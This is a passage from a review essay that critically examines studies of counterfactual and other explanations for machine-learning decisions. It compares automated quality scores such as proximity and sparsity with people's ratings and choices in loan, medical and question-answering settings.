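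Unlike the MACRO team, the iFlip team also had people rate counterfactuals. Three participants rated counterfactuals for ten news articles from 1 to 6 on whether each one sufficiently explained the decision, showed effectively how to reach a different outcome, and proposed something realistic. Three language models then rated the same qualities. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. CGG and FIZLE are two of the existing methods.

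| Quality | Raters | CGG | FIZLE | iFlip | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | People | 2.83 | 3.27 | 5.10 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | Models | 3.20 | 3.10 | 4.53 | 0.76 |
| Overall satisfaction | People | 2.67 | 2.93 | 5.13 | 0.87 |
| Overall satisfaction | Models | 3.10 | 3.07 | 4.47 | 0.82 |
| Feasibility | People | 2.80 | 3.40 | 4.83 | 0.87 |
| Feasibility | Models | 3.93 | 3.80 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

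The gap is wide and the raters agreed well, but the study was very small: three people rated ten articles. It also provides little evidence about how much people value small edits. On the news articles, the rival methods flipped the label between 16% and 53% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 73% to 90% for iFlip with written criticism. The rivals often changed only some mentions of a name, so the article still seemed to be about the original subject. The raters may simply have preferred edits that worked. With two of the three language models, iFlip's edits were less similar to the originals than either rival's, so if anything the ratings favour validity over minimality.

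The judge models agreed fairly well with the people (alpha = 0.72), but the test was easy because it involved telling a finished edit from a half-finished one. This does not show that the judges could choose as people would between two valid counterfactuals when one is closer to the original and the other is more realistic. The judges also disagreed with each other about feasibility, the quality that matters most for recourse.

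### Whether the edits change what people consider relevant

A further automated score compares the edits with passages that people have marked. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence follows from another. For both tasks, people had already marked the words that justified the correct answer. The new score is the share of a model's edits that fall on those words:

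$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{edits on marked words}}{\text{all edits}}$$

If a model changes four words and two of them are marked, the overlap is 0.5.

Larger models did much better on validity and overlap, but closeness to the original was much less related to size. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model flipped its own answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Overlap was between 0.26 and 0.34 for the smallest models in each family and between 0.50 and 0.59 for the largest, so even the largest models made close to half of their edits outside the passages that people had marked. How good these overlap scores are depends on how much of each text people marked, because random edits would also hit some of those words. The study gives no score for random edits.

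Kalyvas and colleagues find that scores for validity and for alignment with human reasoning both rise with model size, and conclude that valid self-explanations are also better aligned. But this pattern does not show that, for any one model, the edits that flip the answer are also the ones that change the relevant words.

The comparison of prompts suggests that the two can come apart. One prompt asked directly for a counterfactual. A second kept the original classification in the conversation. A third made the model list the words behind its answer and then change only words on that list. These are averages over the ten models and two tasks:

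| Prompt | Validity | Closeness | Overlap with marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 62% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Request within the same conversation | 65% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| List the words first | 63% | 0.80 | 0.46 |

Listing the words first gave the smallest edits and the best overlap with human judgement, but hardly changed average validity. For the three largest Qwen models, it raised closeness and overlap on both tasks but lowered validity. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the third prompt makes explanations look more human without making them truer to the model. This resembles a Goodhart effect, because pushing the model towards edits that score well on closeness and overlap weakened the link between those edits and its decisions. But the prompts also differ in other ways, and the effect did not appear in the largest Llama model.

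In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) similarly found that when models of up to 70 billion parameters explained their own answers, the explanations largely matched human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process.

High overlap is not always desirable either. The marked words are people's reasons for the correct answer, and a model may rely on other words. If a classifier called a review positive because it mentioned a popular actor, the most useful counterfactual would change the actor's name and score zero. The loan applicant's invented pets are a similar case. The score also doesn't depend on what the new words are. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not capture whether people find an explanation understandable or useful.

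### Whether readers can predict the model better

A more direct test is whether someone who reads an explanation can predict the model's answers to new inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with people, using 50 yes-or-no questions and seven altered versions of each. People predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions more accurately when they could read its explanation of its original answer. However, those explanations were ordinary written reasoning rather than counterfactuals.

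Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence of the same kind in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using language models as the readers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models' explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the readers' accuracy without them and perfect prediction. However, for 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong answer. These results are more favourable than those of the minimal-edit tests, but the team did not ask these models to write counterfactuals.

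Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, come closest to testing written counterfactuals for their value to a reader. They built an automated investigator that finds odd behaviour in a model, then edits the prompt and reruns it to see which edits change that behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

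The team used thousands of such results to train two models in two ways. First, it trained them to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, the skill that the models in the 2025 study seemed to lack. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. But they showed no special insight into their own behaviour. When two smaller models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

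The second task was to write full explanations, with counterfactuals to support them. Five other models, from weak to strong, then tried to predict the effect of new edits. Explanations written before training did not help any of them. Those written after training helped the weak models but made the strong ones less accurate than they were with the original conversation alone, because the counterfactuals were specific, confidently stated and often wrong.

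## Ratings by people compared with automated scores

To check an automated score against people's opinions, researchers calculate it for a set of explanations, ask people to rate the same explanations, and see how well the two agree. Liedeker and colleagues did this with 85 counterfactuals, seven automated scores and 167 participants recruited online.

### Seven scores and five questions

The team chose three public datasets with features that laypeople can understand. A model predicted whether a mushroom was edible, which of seven obesity levels a person had, or whether a patient had heart disease. The team generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, which pulls the search towards a typical member of the new class. The method found a valid counterfactual for slightly under half of the test cases. The team sampled 30 counterfactuals each for mushrooms and obesity,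 keeping roughly the same mix of automated scores as in the full set, and used all 25 for heart disease.

Each participant rated 12 counterfactuals, four from each dataset. They saw a table with the original values beside the changed ones and answered the five questions about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. About 24 people rated each counterfactual. Someone who gave a good rating on one question tended to do so on the others, so the team averaged the five ratings into a combined quality score. This score includes the rating of how accurate the model's prediction seemed, which is not a rating of the explanation.

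The automated scores were proximity, sparsity, closeness to the data, diversity, the trust score and two others. The oracle score multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained models give to the desired class, so it is high only when both are confident. Completeness measures how far the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the original prediction:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\sum_{i\in C\cap T}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i\in T}|\phi_i|}$$

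Here $\phi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ according to SHAP, a feature attribution method. The set $T$ contains the five most important features, and $C$ contains the features that the counterfactual changes. If the top five have importances of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the counterfactual changes only the first, completeness is 0.4.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounts for about 9% of the variation. With a sample of this size, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.49. The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

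The results for the separate datasets look quite different:

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Scores with the clearest correlations | Size of those correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness to the data, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Not significant |

Diversity correlated negatively with ratings in the mushroom dataset and positively in the obesity dataset, so a pooled correlation near zero can result from two real but opposite relationships. Some correlations are strong. At −0.64, a single score accounts for 41% of the variation in a rating, and a correlation of that size is unlikely to be due to chance even though the team tested 126 of them (seven scores, six ratings and three datasets). Correlations close to 0.37 are less certain, because about six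 of the 126 would pass the significance test by chance.

Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference, since the obesity model chose among seven classes and the others between two. This is a guess, because there were only three datasets. A developer with a new dataset would not know in advance whether to aim for a higher or lower diversity score.

### Which direction people preferred

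Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so a low number is a good rating. The team's reading of the correlations behind both conclusions is correct only if they reversed this scale first. They do not say that they did, and the paper links to no code that would let readers check.

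The average ratings in the paper appear to use the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87, which would make it the explanations' worst quality on a reversed scale but means on the original scale that people found them fairly easy to understand. The original scale fits much better with the results of an earlier study, in which some of the same researchers asked 280 participants the same questions, using credit data. *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, reports that about 75% of those participants considered counterfactuals understandable, but only about 40% considered them detailed enough.

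The team may still have reversed the numbers before calculating the correlations. If they did not, every preference is the opposite of the one they describe. People would have preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and given worse ratings to obesity counterfactuals that covered more of the important features. In the one significant pooled result, counterfactuals with higher trust scores would have received worse ratings. The coding does not affect the sizes of the correlations or the fact that diversity has opposite signs in two datasets.

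The earlier study varied the number of features in an explanation, but it cannot settle the matter. About 35% of participants thought explanations with one feature had enough detail, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. This would support the reversed reading for mushrooms and the published reading for obesity. The comparison also mixes types of explanation. One type, which combined a counterfactual with an "even if" clause, appears in the results only with two or three features, and people rated its level of detail more highly than that of the others. Ordinary counterfactuals were about equally understandable with one, two or three features, so developers have little reason to prefer one change to three for the sake of clarity.

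### How much the weak correlations prove

With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a score that correlates with ratings at below 0.3 would be of little practical use as a substitute for people. That is reasonable when the score is used to judge individual explanations. But developers mostly use these scores to compare algorithms, averaging over hundreds of counterfactuals. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a score that is a poor guide to a single counterfactual might still identify the better algorithm. The study could not test this because it used only one algorithm.

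Noise in the ratings also weakens the correlations. Participants often disagreed about the same counterfactual, and the average combined quality varied little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points on the four-point scale. If individual ratings of the same counterfactual had a standard deviation of 0.7, averages of 24 ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 from chance alone, which would account for roughly 40% of the observed variance. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.38.

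Range restriction may have had a similar effect, since the method had already optimised every counterfactual for closeness to the original and to the new class. All 85 were also valid, so the study could not show how much people care about validity. The results therefore show that score differences among one method's successful outputs do not reliably predict ratings. They do not show how people would rate a counterfactual with 3 changes compared with one with 15, or whether harder optimisation makes the scores less informative.

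The team also tested whether several scores together could predict the ratings. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of predictive model, training on four fifths of a dataset's counterfactuals and testing on the rest. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does as well as always guessing the average rating, and negative for one that does worse. Linear regression averaged −1.25, so its squared errors were more than twice those of guessing the average. Random forests did best, but averaged −0.47.

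Liedeker and colleagues see this as evidence of a "structural mismatch" between the scores and what people value, but a lack of data could produce the same result. For heart disease, each model learned from only 20 counterfactuals, and a model with seven inputs can easily find patterns in 20 cases that do not hold in the next five. The best result they describe for that dataset is an $R^2$ of 0.33, from a random forest that predicted satisfaction from three scores. This is probably too optimistic, because it is the highest of 127 attempts. Performance declined as they added more scores, as one would also expect with a small sample. It would take several hundred rated counterfactuals to tell whether the scores lack the relevant information or the models had too little data to extract it.

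### Ratings that predict other ratings

People's own ratings of specific qualities predict their satisfaction much better than automated scores do. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Domnich, Välja and colleagues wrote 30 short scenarios and had 206 people rate all of them on eight qualities. In one scenario, participants imagined being a 31-year-old divorced woman who works 20 hours a week, earns less than average, and would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. The team started from the outputs of real algorithms but altered some to cover a wider range of quality. Some scenarios suggested impossible changes, such as a different age, or steps in the wrong direction, such as less education.

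After excluding ten careless participants, the team used the ratings in a follow-up, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*. A linear regression gave each quality a weight, which is the expected rise in satisfaction when that quality's rating rises by one point and the others stay the same:

| Quality | What participants judged | Weight |
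|---|---|---|
| Trust | The changes would bring about the desired outcome | 0.362 |
| Feasibility | The changes are practical and realistic | 0.358 |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficient | 0.170 |
| Complexity | From too simple (−2) to too complex (2) | 0.080 |
| Consistency | The parts do not contradict one another | 0.067 |
| Fairness | The explanation is unbiased and avoids sensitive features | 0.017 (not significant) |
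| Understandability | The wording is clear | −0.069 |

Together, the seven ratings explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction. They explained about 72% in scenarios the team had not used to fit the regression. Without trust and feasibility, the figure fell to 58%.

In the loan example, suppose an applicant rates the feasibility of getting another degree at 2 out of 6 and that of a smaller loan with a slightly higher income at 5. If her other ratings were equal, the regression would predict about one point more satisfaction with the second option, although the degree scores better on both proximity and sparsity.

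But this does not support the automated scores, because every input to the regression is a rating by people. To use it on a new counterfactual, a developer would have to ask people how feasible and trustworthy it is, and could just as easily ask whether they are satisfied. The study did not test any formula for distance or plausibility. Proximity could replace the feasibility ratings only if it predicted them, and the regression gives no evidence that it does.

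The strong fit is also partly due to the study's design. Participants rated overall satisfaction by responding to "This scenario effectively explains how to reach a different outcome" and trust by responding to "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome". Someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other. Each participant also gave all eight ratings of a scenario one after another. Ratings of feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness mostly rose and fell together, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that people judge an explanation as a whole. The weights therefore do not show that making a counterfactual more feasible would raise satisfaction by the stated amount. Testing that would require an experiment that changes only feasibility.

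The deliberately bad scenarios also made prediction easier. Average satisfaction per scenario ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale, a far wider spread than among the algorithm's unaltered outputs in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. Automated scores, at least those that can detect an absurd recommendation, might have looked better on these scenarios too.

The result for complexity bears most directly on sparsity, but a linear regression cannot capture a relationship that rises and then falls. The best answer on the complexity scale is 0, the midpoint. Satisfied participants mostly chose it, while dissatisfied ones more often chose the extremes. The small regression weight is therefore poor evidence for the team's conclusion that complexity is largely independent of satisfaction. The average answer was −0.26, so participants found the scenarios slightly too simple overall.

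The team also reports that people with a medical background or machine learning experience rated differently from others. The evidence for this is thin, because the team tested six background characteristics and the two significant results (p = 0.016 and p = 0.030) would no longer be significant after a standard correction for six tests.

### What a rater can judge

Ratings are good evidence of whether people find an explanation clear, believable and worth acting on. If people consistently say that a recommendation is impossible for them to carry out, a better proximity score does not make it useful. Ratings are also the only direct measure of satisfaction, since only the people who receive an explanation can report how satisfied they are with it.

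Raters cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is true of the model. The participants who rated "trust" in the 30 scenarios were judging whether the changes would work in the world as they know it. The researchers had altered some of the scenarios, so a recommendation could seem convincing even if it would not have flipped the original model's output. An applicant might also rate advice about income highly and advice about her number of pets poorly, although only the advice about pets would reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant.

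This matters most when the purpose is to contest a decision. A counterfactual that changes a defendant's race, as in the bail example, would probably get low ratings for feasibility and fairness. In the data from Domnich and colleagues, every scenario with low fairness ratings also had low satisfaction ratings. A developer who optimised for satisfaction could therefore hide the counterfactuals that expose discrimination, which would make satisfaction a poor proxy too, even though the ratings come from people.

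Participants in these studies were also imagining someone else's situation, so they could easily call earning a bachelor's degree feasible because they would not have to do it themselves.

### Scores that may lose their value with use

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, tried to measure whether scores become less informative as developers optimise them, which neither of the studies above examined. They looked at another kind of explanation, using HotpotQA, a public benchmark in which a system answers a question from ten Wikipedia articles and explains its answer by picking out the sentences that support it. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which is high only if both the answer and the chosen sentences match those that human annotators marked as correct.

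The team took ten real systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or sentences. Five crowdworkers rated each system, 75 in total, and each person rated 25 answers. For each answer, they judged whether it was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether the explanation helped them understand how the system reached its answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required.

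The automated scores for answers agreed well with people's judgements of correctness. The scores for explanations agreed less well with people's ratings, with most correlations below 0.5. These correlations are Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Schuff and colleagues review earlier studies of written explanations that found similar results. In one, the best of 11 automated scores correlated at 0.39 with people's ratings, while two kinds of human rating correlated at 0.82 with each other.

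One of the artificial systems gave the annotators' own answers and sentences, so its joint-F1 was perfect. People rated its usability at 83 out of 100, below seven of the ten real systems. Another gave the correct answers but returned every sentence of all ten articles. Its joint-F1 was 0.12, and its usability rating was 86. With five raters per system, a three-point gap means little, but joint-F1 clearly did not reflect how usable people found the two systems.

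A third system paired random answers with the correct sentences. Its joint-F1 was 0.02, but people rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct, because the sentences let them see that the answer was wrong. Explanations that expose a mistake are valuable, but they get a low joint-F1 because the answer is wrong.

Schuff and colleagues sorted the real systems by submission date and calculated the correlation between joint-F1 and each rating within a moving 12-month window. The correlations were moderately positive at first, then shrank, and some became negative. The team concludes that joint-F1 lost its value as developers competed to raise it. Few other studies of explanations have tried to measure such a change. Because the ratings all came from a single study, a change in public taste between the early and late systems cannot explain the decline.

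The evidence is still weak. Ten systems were submitted over about three years, so an average window contains only three or four of them. Four systems form six pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's tau by a third. The team reports neither the number of systems in each window nor the margin of error. Neighbouring windows also share most of their systems, which makes the decline look smoother than it would with independent measurements.

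A split by score instead of date shows a similar pattern. Nine of the ten real systems had a rank on the leaderboard. Among the four with the lowest joint-F1 (0.58 to 0.66), the published usability averages follow the same order as joint-F1 in five of six pairs and tie in the sixth. Among the top five (0.71 to 0.77), the two measures agree on four of ten pairs and disagree on five. If the better systems mostly came later, as usually happens on a leaderboard, the weaker agreement among high-scoring systems would by itself make the correlation fall over time.

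That could be a Goodhart effect, in which the later systems gained points in ways that did not help users. Alternatively, all the top systems may have been good, and five raters per system too few to tell them apart. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need many more raters for the top systems, and ideally a comparison with systems whose developers were not trying to raise joint-F1. Even a clear result would not transfer directly to counterfactuals, because joint-F1 measures agreement with human annotations, while proximity measures only distance.

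### An audit with fraud analysts

In a more recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked people to make decisions as well as give ratings. The team compared eight versions of Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution, using two kinds of model and five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. A Shapley value measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when a feature's real value is supplied alongside those of various subsets of the other features. The versions differ in what they put in place of the missing values.

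The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others already knew about Shapley values. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four most influential features, with a short text for each feature. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

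The team reports the effects as odds ratios, adjusted for such things as the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For accuracy and confidence, the comparison is with no explanation, and for clarity it is with the average explanation. These are five of the eight versions:

| What replaces missing values | Result on automated scores | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
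|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Best on deletion | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Cases with a chosen range of outputs | Sparsest, best on insertion | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Each feature drawn separately from the data | Joint worst on insertion, middling on deletion and sparsity | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values from similar cases | Least sparse | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from counterfactuals | Worst on deletion | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |

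Deletion measures how quickly the model's confidence falls when the most important features are removed, and insertion measures how quickly it rises when they are restored. The versions that scored best on these two tests were the ones participants found most confusing. A participant with a 50% chance of calling an average explanation clear would have a 36% chance of calling it clear if it came from the version that used zeros, and a 60% chance if it came from the version that drew each feature separately.

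None of the eight versions had a significant effect on accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on a machine's output. The margins of error for accuracy are wide enough that a modest benefit or harm is possible, and higher confidence does not by itself show that people followed the model when it was wrong. Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) found that the counterfactuals people liked better also helped them do better in a game.

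The team then tested whether the automated scores of an individual explanation predicted its clarity or the participant's confidence. None had a positive association with either, and sparsity had a negative association with confidence. The team takes this as evidence against the assumption that simpler explanations are easier to understand. They show the association only in a chart, without stating its size, and its direction is open to doubt. They measured sparsity as

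$$\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i\phi_i^2}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$. This ratio is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and 2 if four features share it equally, so a lower value means a sparser explanation. If the team used the ratio as it stands, a negative association would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations, the opposite of their conclusion. The averages for the eight versions do not resolve this. The least sparse version raised confidence the most, but the second least sparse hardly changed it.

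Sparsity here also refers to how a feature attribution spreads its weight over all the features (54 in the fraud data), not to the number of changes in a counterfactual. Participants saw only the top four features, so an explanation that spread its weight over 10 features and one that spread it over 40 would both have appeared as four bars.

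## Studies of which changes people accept or choose

In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and gave each person advice based on their own profile. This put participants closer to a real applicant's position than most rating studies do.

### Advice built from people's own profiles

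Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They reported 16 facts about their home, education, job, skills and use of social media, then waited two weeks for the decision. The lender rejected every application, and each participant then received five plans for getting the loan. Each plan showed the participant's profile beside that of someone the lender would approve and highlighted the differences. The team had collected 4,057 of these other profiles beforehand to draw from.

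For each participant, the team chose one of the plans with the fewest changes, one of those with the shortest distance, and three more at random. The plans therefore required from 1 to 14 changes. This wide spread largely avoids the range restriction that makes Liedeker and colleagues' correlations hard to interpret.

Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on two questions, whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The team discarded 72 of the 1,810 sets of answers because the plan included a change the participant considered impossible. They then fitted smooth curves to the remaining 1,738, allowing for differences between participants.

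People's willingness to act on a plan was related to both its sparsity and its proximity (p < 0.001 for both). Willingness fell as the distance grew, then levelled off. Neither measure was related to whether people accepted the plan as a reasonable explanation (p = 1.00 for sparsity, p = 0.347 for proximity).

The participants' comments help explain the difference. One person, whose plan changed only junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" and rated the explanation 2 out of 7. Another, whose plan added only a little telework each day, wrote "Almost same" and rated it 1. But a plan with ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, got a 7 as an explanation. Small changes did better on the question about acting. A participant whose plan required only longer working hours would do it "in a heartbeat", while one who faced 11 changes objected to the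 time and money they would take.

A reason for a rejection has to explain why the lender approved one applicant and not another. If the two are almost identical, the decision looks arbitrary, and people doubt that they have heard the real reason. Advice on getting approved only has to work, and a smaller change is easier to make. An applicant who misses a bank's income cut-off by $100 therefore has an easy route to approval, but may find the explanation hard to believe even though it is true.

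The doubters in this experiment were right, because the fictional lender had a hidden rule that rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income. Every participant had asked for a third of their income, so all were rejected, and approval would have required an income a third higher. The researchers left income out of the profiles because otherwise every plan would have recommended raising it. Participants therefore saw only the incidental differences between themselves and someone who earned more. Telework, for example, played no part in the rejection, so doing more of it would not have changed the decision.

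The hidden rule limits what the acceptance result can show. A minimal-edit method applied to a real model returns a single change only if that change flips the output, whereas the single changes in this study came from people who happened to resemble the participant. The study is good evidence that closeness alone does not make an explanation convincing, but it does not show how people would respond to a close counterfactual based on the real cause.

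Minimal-edit methods produce plans at the short end of the distance scale, where people were more willing to act when the distance was shorter. The result about action therefore favours these methods more than the team's conclusion does, which is that the findings cast doubt on the assumption behind recourse research. People were most willing to carry out the plans with good proximity and sparsity, although *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* describes the study as showing that people rated such plans poorly. Beyond the point where the curve flattens, distance is of little use for choosing between plans, probably because people have already ruled them all out. Tominaga and colleagues sensibly recommend a firm upper limit on distance. All of these results concern what people in one country said they would do about an imaginary loan.

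In a later study by the same team, people who considered a plan reasonable were much more likely to accept the automated decision itself, according to the research review in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that lenders have an interest in plans that sound reasonable. As the car-loan experiment shows, such a plan can get top ratings without mentioning the actual cause.

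### Explanations that name an extra feature

A large change that leaves a model's output the same might give a stronger reason for a decision than a tiny change that alters it. A semi-factual is a changed version of an input for which the model still gives the same output, usually expressed as an "even if" sentence. For example, a bank that refuses someone a $70,000 loan might add that it would have refused even $10,000, which tells the applicant that the amount was not the main problem. An algorithm for semi-factuals typically looks for the largest change to one feature that leaves the decision the same, so a greater distance from the original input counts as better.

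*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) presents a method that also names a second feature to explain why the decision stays the same. The method moves from the original application to the semi-factual in small steps and uses SHAP to measure each feature's influence at every step. As the loan amount rises, for example, it supports approval less, while another feature, such as the credit score, may gain influence even though its value stays the same. The method picks the feature whose influence grows most consistently. A successful applicant might read that she would still have been approved for $65,000 because her credit score is fair.

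Fifteen people each compared two versions of the explanation for 32 loan decisions and chose the one they thought more useful to the customer. They chose the version with the extra feature 69% of the time when the bank had approved the loan and 80% of the time when it had refused. In a second study, 15 other people compared pairs of semi-factuals without the extra feature. They chose the one with the larger change and stronger shift in influence 69% of the time for approvals and 81% for refusals.

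These results count against the idea that shorter explanations are better. Sparsity does not measure the improvement because it counts only the features that change, and the extra feature stays the same. But the samples are small, and the significance tests appear to treat hundreds of choices by 15 people as independent, which would exaggerate the certainty. The study also lacked a version that named an irrelevant feature, so people may have liked being given any reason, whether or not it was the right one.

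### Choosing between two counterfactuals

Choosing between options is closer to an applicant's real situation than rating them one at a time. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues ran two studies of this kind for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They invented 100,000 loan applications with five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan amount. They trained a decision tree to approve or reject the applications, and followed its branches from each rejected application to nearby approvals.

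In a pilot study, 20 online workers saw 20 rejected applications, each with two counterfactuals, and chose the more acceptable one. They chose the counterfactual favoured by proximity in 63.81% of cases and the one favoured by sparsity in about 69%. The team concludes that neither score captures users' preferences well enough.

However, these rates apply only to pairs in which ordinary proximity favoured one option and the weighted version favoured the other, because the team used no other pairs. The weights were fixed and reflected how hard the team thought each feature was to change. If the two measures agree on half of all possible pairs, and people choose the option favoured by both 90% of the time, proximity would match about 77% of choices overall.

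The pilot does show that the researchers' weights were worse than no weights. Participants chose the option with the lower weighted distance only 36.29% of the time. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the weights and with one another. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less. No single set of weights could have suited two others, one of whom ranked credit score as the second easiest of the five features to change and the other as the hardest.

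### Learning a person's own weights

The team therefore estimated separate weights for each person, using a method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed and tested only in simulation. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which can rank players from the results of their matches. Here the players are features. If a person chooses a plan that raises income over a plan that requires more education, income has won a match against education. The model gives each feature $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that this person would rather change feature $i$ than feature $j$ is

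$$P_{i>j}=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

The fitting procedure estimates the strengths that best account for the person's choices, while shrinking them all towards zero. Without this shrinkage, a feature the person never chose would get an infinitely low strength. If someone prefers a smaller loan to more education in nine choices out of ten, the two strengths differ by about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), or slightly less with shrinkage.

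The cost of changing a feature is then $-\beta_i$. The team rescales the costs to add up to 1 and uses them as the weights $w_i$ in a personal version of proximity:

$$\text{weighted proximity}(x,x')=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,\frac{|x_i-x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

This procedure pulls the strengths towards zero, which makes them add up to zero, so the costs cannot be rescaled by simple division. The team must have transformed them first but does not explain how, and the choice of transformation determines whether education counts as twice or ten times as costly as income. The method also counts a win for income in the same way whether the plan required an extra $500 or an extra $50,000. The weights may therefore partly reflect the sizes of the changes in the pairs that a person happened to see.

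Even so, the weights predicted people's choices well. The main study began with 43 people, many from student mailing lists at an American university, and 41 completed both hour-long video interviews. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices, from which the team estimated that person's weights. In the second, each person saw 15 new pairs in which one option had the better ordinary proximity and the other had the better score on that person's own weights. Participants chose the option their own weights favoured 80.2% of the time. Thirty-one of the 41 did so in at least 70% of the pairs, and only two did so in fewer than half. When the weights were the same for everyone, most participants chose the favoured option 40% to 60% of the time.

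This is fairly strong evidence that ordinary proximity leaves out something people care about, because choices made in one interview predicted choices in another. It is weaker evidence about a Goodhart effect, because a decision tree offers few counterfactuals for each applicant, which limited how much the search could optimise.

For the woman with the rejected $15,000 application, personal weights can reverse the ranking. Option A was one more level of education, and option B was $4,000 more income with a loan $5,000 smaller. The weights below are invented, and a lower distance is better:

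| Applicant | Education weight | Income weight | Loan weight | Distance of A | Distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proximity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Would have to start a degree | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| Is one term short of a degree | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.120 |

If income and loan amount have equal weights, option B becomes nearer than A when education's weight is only 1.16 times as large as theirs. Small disagreements about effort can therefore change which counterfactual is nearest.

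Collecting the choices takes time, and not everyone will complete 25 comparisons to get a loan. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* presents a method that offers the applicant a few options, updates its estimate of how difficult each action is for her, and continues with the new estimate. In a fictional lending task, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) compared similar guided questions with an interface that let people try any changes they liked. The results suggest that people may see guided questions as more efficient, but participants felt less free to explore "what-if" scenarios when using them.

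### Changes that people rule out

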